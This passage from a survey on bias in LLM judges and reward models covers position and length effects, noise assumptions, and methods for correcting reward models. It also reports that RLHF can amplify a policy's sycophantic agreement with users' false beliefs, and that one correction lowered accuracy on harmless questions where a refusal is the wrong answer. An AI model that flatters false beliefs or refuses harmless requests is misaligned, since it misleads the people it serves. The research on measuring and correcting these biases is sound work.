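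Predictions on new prompts give better evidence that position matters. The table compares models with and without a position term on four datasets with 65,208 verdicts in total.

| Dataset | AI judges | Loss without position | Loss with position | Changes among the three least sensitive judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 18 | 0.623 | 0.482 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 0.609 | 0.505 | 1 |
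| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.521 | 0.437 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0 |

The loss fell by 14% to 23%. Adding terms for length and for a judge's preference for its own model family reduced it much less. The last column matters to developers who drop judges that seem insensitive. Without a position term, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 judges on UltraFeedback, but with one it ranked 15th.

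On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts, adding a position term also changed which of six chatbots ranked first. The model without the term ranked claude-v1 first, and the model with it ranked GPT-4 first, which matches the order from 1,689 human votes. The rest of the order already matched the human votes without the term. The position term improved the scores' predictions of the human votes only slightly, lowering the loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

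These judges are all language models, and people seem to have much smaller position effects, at least on average. Even if position caused all of the second response's small lead in HelpSteer2-Preference, the magnitude of D would be about 0.07, and the apparent sensitivity would fall by less than half a percent. The French votes split almost evenly between the two positions.

Individual annotators can have strong position biases even when their combined choices split evenly. Suppose half the annotators pick the first of two equal responses 80% of the time and the other half pick the second 80% of the time. The biases cancel in the total, but D² is 0.36 for both groups, so the pooled choices would appear only 64% as sensitive to quality. A reward model trained on them would have score gaps that are too small, which would give the usual penalty on the policy more weight than the developer intended.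 Checking for this requires many judgements per annotator.

### The wrong kind of noise

The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise with a fixed spread. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a method that does not assume a particular noise distribution. They simulated comparisons among about 100 items, with three covariates that also affected the results. The table gives the average error for an item whose true score was 0.46.

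| Noise in the simulation | Bradley-Terry error | Flexible method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Logistic, but narrower than assumed | +0.21 | −0.02 |
| Lopsided, with two peaks | +0.22 | +0.01 |
| Logistic, as assumed | +0.01 | −0.07 |

When its noise assumption was wrong, the Bradley-Terry model overestimated the score by 36% to 47%. For an item with half the true score, the errors were about half as large. The model therefore stretched the scores but did not reverse their order.

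The second row suggests that the spread of the noise caused most of the error. In that row, the noise had the shape that the model assumes, but the error was as large as with the other shapes. To compare the methods fairly, Song and colleagues had fixed the effect of one covariate at its true value of 1. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the spread of the noise, so it couldn't rescale its estimates to fit the data. A reward model normally has no effect fixed in this way, so narrower noise would just enlarge all its score gaps.

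Song and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry estimates for the other two covariates stayed accurate under every kind of noise. They suggest this is because each covariate's effect is estimated from every comparison, while an item's score depends only on the comparisons that include it. The design of the simulation offers a simpler explanation, which makes the finding less reassuring for estimates of annotator bias. Each of these two covariates affected the results both directly and through the covariate with the fixed effect. The two effects cancelled exactly, so the total effect was zero and would stay zero if stretched.

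Wrong assumptions about noise can distort bias estimates in other designs. Suppose annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in their early reward models, and one extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of their other choices. When two responses are equally good, the apparent length effect is 0.45. When one response is 4 points better, random answers limit how often it can win, and the apparent effect falls to 0.13. A researcher who assumes plain logistic noise could conclude that annotators stop caring about length when one response is obviously better, even though their preference for length hasn't changed.

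The flexible method needs a covariate that varies continuously, affects the result in a known direction and has a wide enough range to outweigh all other factors. For basketball games, Song and colleagues used the difference between the teams' recent winning percentages. Preference data has no obvious equivalent, since even a very large difference in length would not make people prefer a useless response.

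### Data that can separate the explanations

Showing the same pair of responses in both orders lets a researcher separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, provided that the dataset records which response came first. If each annotator judges many such pairs, the researcher can estimate a position effect for each annotator.

Repeated judgements by the same person distinguish random slips from stable differences in taste. If 75% of annotators choose A over B, each of them might choose A three times out of four, or three quarters of them might always choose A. If we ask everyone again, each person's two answers should match 62.5% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. People may remember their earlier answer, so the repeats should be spaced out. Repetition can't distinguish a small difference between A and B from a large one that annotators rarely notice.

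To separate length from quality, researchers can edit a response so that only its length changes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* uses a short and a long version of each text, with the same facts, and assigns both versions the same quality score. When a judge compares the two, quality cancels and the log-odds depend only on the length and position effects. Changing the length effect in the model had no effect on the fit without these pairs, but changed the log-likelihood by 173 units in the largest sets once they were included. The method requires edits that leave quality unchanged, so adding empty clauses is suitable, but lengthening an explanation in a way that helps the reader is not.

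Response times could help with differences that are hard to see. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed, a single choice contained only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap between the two options, while the response time contained 0.035 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so 0.035 bits is little for one judgement, but it could add up over many. Eye movements were informative too. One extra second spent looking at an option was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in true quality. People may look longer at an option because they already prefer it, so this doesn't show that looking caused the choice.

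Correcting a bias that everyone shares may require labels from a more reliable source, such as experts with time to check the facts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* applied a length correction only if the corrected scores agreed with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of items, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The test was also strict. Even with 40 labels, only 59% of the corrections passed for judges whose preference for length was unrelated to quality.

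## Correcting reward models for biases in their data

The comparison loss does not distinguish the reasons for a choice from features that merely accompany it. If chosen responses tend to be longer, a reward model learns to score long responses higher, whether or not annotators chose them for their length. Developers have tried to correct such biases by changing the training data, the weight of each comparison, or the finished model.

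### How a reward model absorbs a bias

Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, so the weight on length tends to increase while longer responses are chosen more often than the model predicts.

A reward model can learn to favor longer responses even if annotators don't care about length. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate response 90% of the time, and the more accurate response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The longer response then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. A model that can detect length but not accuracy would give longer responses a reward that is ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66 higher.

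Real datasets contain such patterns. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open datasets in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many reward models. When only one response contained a list, that response won 65.5% of the time.

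### How training a policy amplifies it

A small score advantage for one kind of response can make the policy strongly favour it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this with the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/τ). Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction, a gap that corresponds to only 62% of annotators preferring agreement.

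| Penalty weight τ | Responses that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

Average scores can be misleading when the penalty is weak. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and training with τ at 10 makes them very slightly rarer. With τ at 1, training favours the few high-scoring responses enough to raise agreement from 20% to 39%.

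To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses produced more agreement on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less on the rest.

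Bias can also build up over repeated rounds of a policy generating new responses, a model judging them and developers training on the judgements. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of qualities the policy favoured moved further from the original mix as the rounds went on.

### Balancing the data

An early remedy for length bias was to balance the training data so that length didn't predict which response was preferred. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, did this with about 222,000 comparisons. They sorted the pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two responses. Within each bucket, they then equalised the number of pairs that the longer response had won and lost, which removes more of the bias when the buckets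 are narrower.

Balancing the data can create a bias against long responses if they really are better. In the accuracy example, longer responses win 66 of every 100 comparisons, so a developer could balance the data by discarding 32 of those wins at random. A reward model that could judge accuracy would then fit the remaining pairs best by subtracting 0.66 from the longer response's reward, even though annotators were indifferent to length.

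Hou and colleagues don't compare their reward model with one trained on unbalanced data, so the benefit of balancing the data and any loss of accuracy are unknown. They acknowledge that some bias remained. After reinforcement learning, their 32-billion-parameter policy's average response grew from 306 to 380 tokens, while a 6-billion-parameter policy's shrank from 255 to 237.

### Adding edited pairs

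Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one feature at a time, which let them test reward models before correcting them. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote a response and then rewrote it to add the feature, for example by making it longer. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, such as tone, so GPT-4o rewrote that version again to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both were rewrites, the accidental changes should largely cancel.

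Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions were technical. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people, and the version with jargon in 48%, compared with 21% for people. They chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose them about as often.

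The jargon result suggests how the bias arose. In the Skywork sample, responses with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons against responses without it, yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two responses. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies other qualities that annotators like.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human annotators. On the paper's measure of agreement, three people choosing at random would score 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared ties. The annotators scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so their majority verdict on a single pair is an unreliable standard for these two features.

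To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The original chosen response remained the winner. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also added some ordinary comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

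| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, the general benchmark, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The models had not valued lists or sycophancy more than people did, so pushing them away from these features probably overcorrected. In the edited pairs, the feature always appears in the losing response, so the model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it.

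Labelling an edited pair as a tie avoids that problem, because ties pull the two scores together, but someone still has to decide whether the two responses are equally good. *Patterning in Practice* describes a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model, adding ties between equally good responses reduces reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) presents a way to choose the most useful ties from a fixed pool, for developers who can't train on all of them.

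### Reweighting the comparisons

Wang, Donoway and Murfet keep the existing comparisons and change how much each one counts. Their target comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each response appears in a short version, a detailed one and a detailed one with formatting. The correct response is more elaborate than the wrong one in the Easy part, equally elaborate in the Normal part and less elaborate in the Hard part. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three parts.

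The researchers first train a reward model normally and then sample many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fit a training pair well also tend to do well on the Hard part, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They measure this with the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers then look for the smallest overall change in weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and set

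weight of pair j = 1 + α · s_j

where s_j is the calculated change for pair j and α is the strength of the correction. If a weight comes out negative, they swap the chosen and rejected responses. This happened to 5.3% of the 74,508 Skywork pairs, so the correction overrules some of the original judgements.

They retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with either one target for the whole benchmark or separate targets for five subject areas. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

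| Test | Original weights | One target | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With one target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. It also fell slightly on Normal, the most informative of the three because style can neither help nor hurt there. The model relied less on style but became no better at judging content. The researchers used the benchmark both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

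As a side effect, the simpler target lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on the Easy version of RM-Bench's harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is a proper answer rather than a refusal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently because they looked like evidence of a preference for length. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard.

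Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, but the weights can be reused. They raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model. More and better data may improve accuracy much more. The best model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers curated tens of millions of pairs, scores 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard.

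### Calibrating scores to Chatbot Arena

Votes from outside the training data can show when a reward model overrates a chatbot. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models gave very high scores to a version of Gemma trained on preferences, but its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes, was much less impressive. This CHARM is unrelated to the similarly named method for role-playing chatbots.

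The researchers generated responses to 20,000 instructions with this model and with GPT-4o-mini. They then looked for a constant Δ that, when added to every score of the overrated model, makes its average predicted win rate match the rate its Elo rating implies:

average of σ(s_overrated + Δ − s_reference) = win rate from Elo

Suppose the overrated model leads by 3, 1 and 0.5 on three prompts and trails by 1 on a fourth. Its predicted win rate is 64%. If the Elo ratings imply 36%, Δ is about −1.65, and the model keeps only its first win. The researchers relabelled all their pairs this way and trained the reward model further on the new labels.

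Further training on the corrected labels raised average accuracy on RM-Bench by 0.74 points across five reward models. The model that improved most gained 1.6 points overall and 5.2 on chat prompts. The model with the smallest initial mismatch lost 0.3 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where the other four improved. Further training on the uncorrected labels helped little, so the relabelling accounts for most of the gain.

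Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method makes reward models more robust to style, but their results by difficulty don't clearly support this. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Easy and 1.4 on Normal but fell by 0.5 on Hard, where resistance to style matters most. The method also reversed some preferences instead of removing them. For one reward model, emoji had appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, but only 0.6 times as often after the correction. A constant penalty on one chatbot's responses penalizes everything typical of them, including any good qualities.

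### Deciding which features should not count

Every correction requires deciding which influences on annotators are illegitimate, and the comparisons alone can't settle that. They can show that annotators prefer responses with lists, but not whether the lists make the responses better. Xing's proof implies that a taste shared by all annotators can be indistinguishable from quality in the comparison data.

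Researchers therefore use outside standards, and these conflict. If a reward model should match people's choices between edited versions, the higher scores it gave lists needed no correction. Under RM-Bench's standard, formatting should never outweigh correctness. Calibrating to Chatbot Arena means accepting its voters' preference for longer responses, which style control showed. Kim and colleagues try to keep the policy's mix of qualities the same as in the original human data, which preserves any biases the first annotators had.

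*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of features that includes length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it corrects the features that most influence the scores, without using any human judgements of that dataset. But a strong influence, such as that of length, may be legitimate, so automating the choice of features doesn't remove the need to decide which influences are biases.

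Correcting for sycophancy may require a lot of outside knowledge. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the policy that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing response. In the example with a constant gap, the penalty would be 0.5. The developer must reliably detect agreement and know which users are wrong, since agreeing with a correct user is fine. The researchers did not test the penalty in training.

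The standard is less contentious for some prompts. RM-Bench checked code by running it and mathematical answers against known solutions, so correctness did not depend on presentation. Even there, knowing the right standard did not guarantee a large improvement. Reweighting with a single target raised Hard accuracy by 13.7 points in mathematics but by only 0.3 in code.

### What happened to the trained policies

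Zhu and colleagues, unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues or Wang, Donoway and Murfet, trained a policy with their corrected reward model. They used DPO on pairs the model had labelled. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the chatbot satisfied 74.5% of instructions by the most lenient measure, compared with 72.3% when the uncorrected model supplied the labels. By the strictest measure, the figures were 57.7% and 56.2%. These differences are small, and the test doesn't measure whether the chatbot's style became less biased.

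Liu, Miao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They edit only η, the final list of weights that turns a response's features into a score. If C is the direction in which the features tend to change as a response gets longer, the edited weights are

η′ = η − λ · (η · C / C · C) · C

Setting λ to 1 removes all the weight along that direction. The researchers choose λ to change the scores as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a set limit. Across five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose by 8.3 points on average. The other two benchmarks in their main results also focus on bias, so they might not reveal losses elsewhere.

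They then trained two policies by reinforcement learning, one with a reward model's original version and the other with its edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' responses from 1 to 10.

| Policy and reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
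| Edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original scores made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. The edit prevented most or all of this without lowering quality. The evidence comes from only two small policies, one reward model and one AI judge.

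The strength of a correction matters more once a policy trains on the scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction for a reward that did not come from human comparisons and initially favoured short answers. Without the correction, responses became 35% shorter during training. At full strength, they became 34% longer, and at two intermediate strengths their length changed by −4% and +13%.
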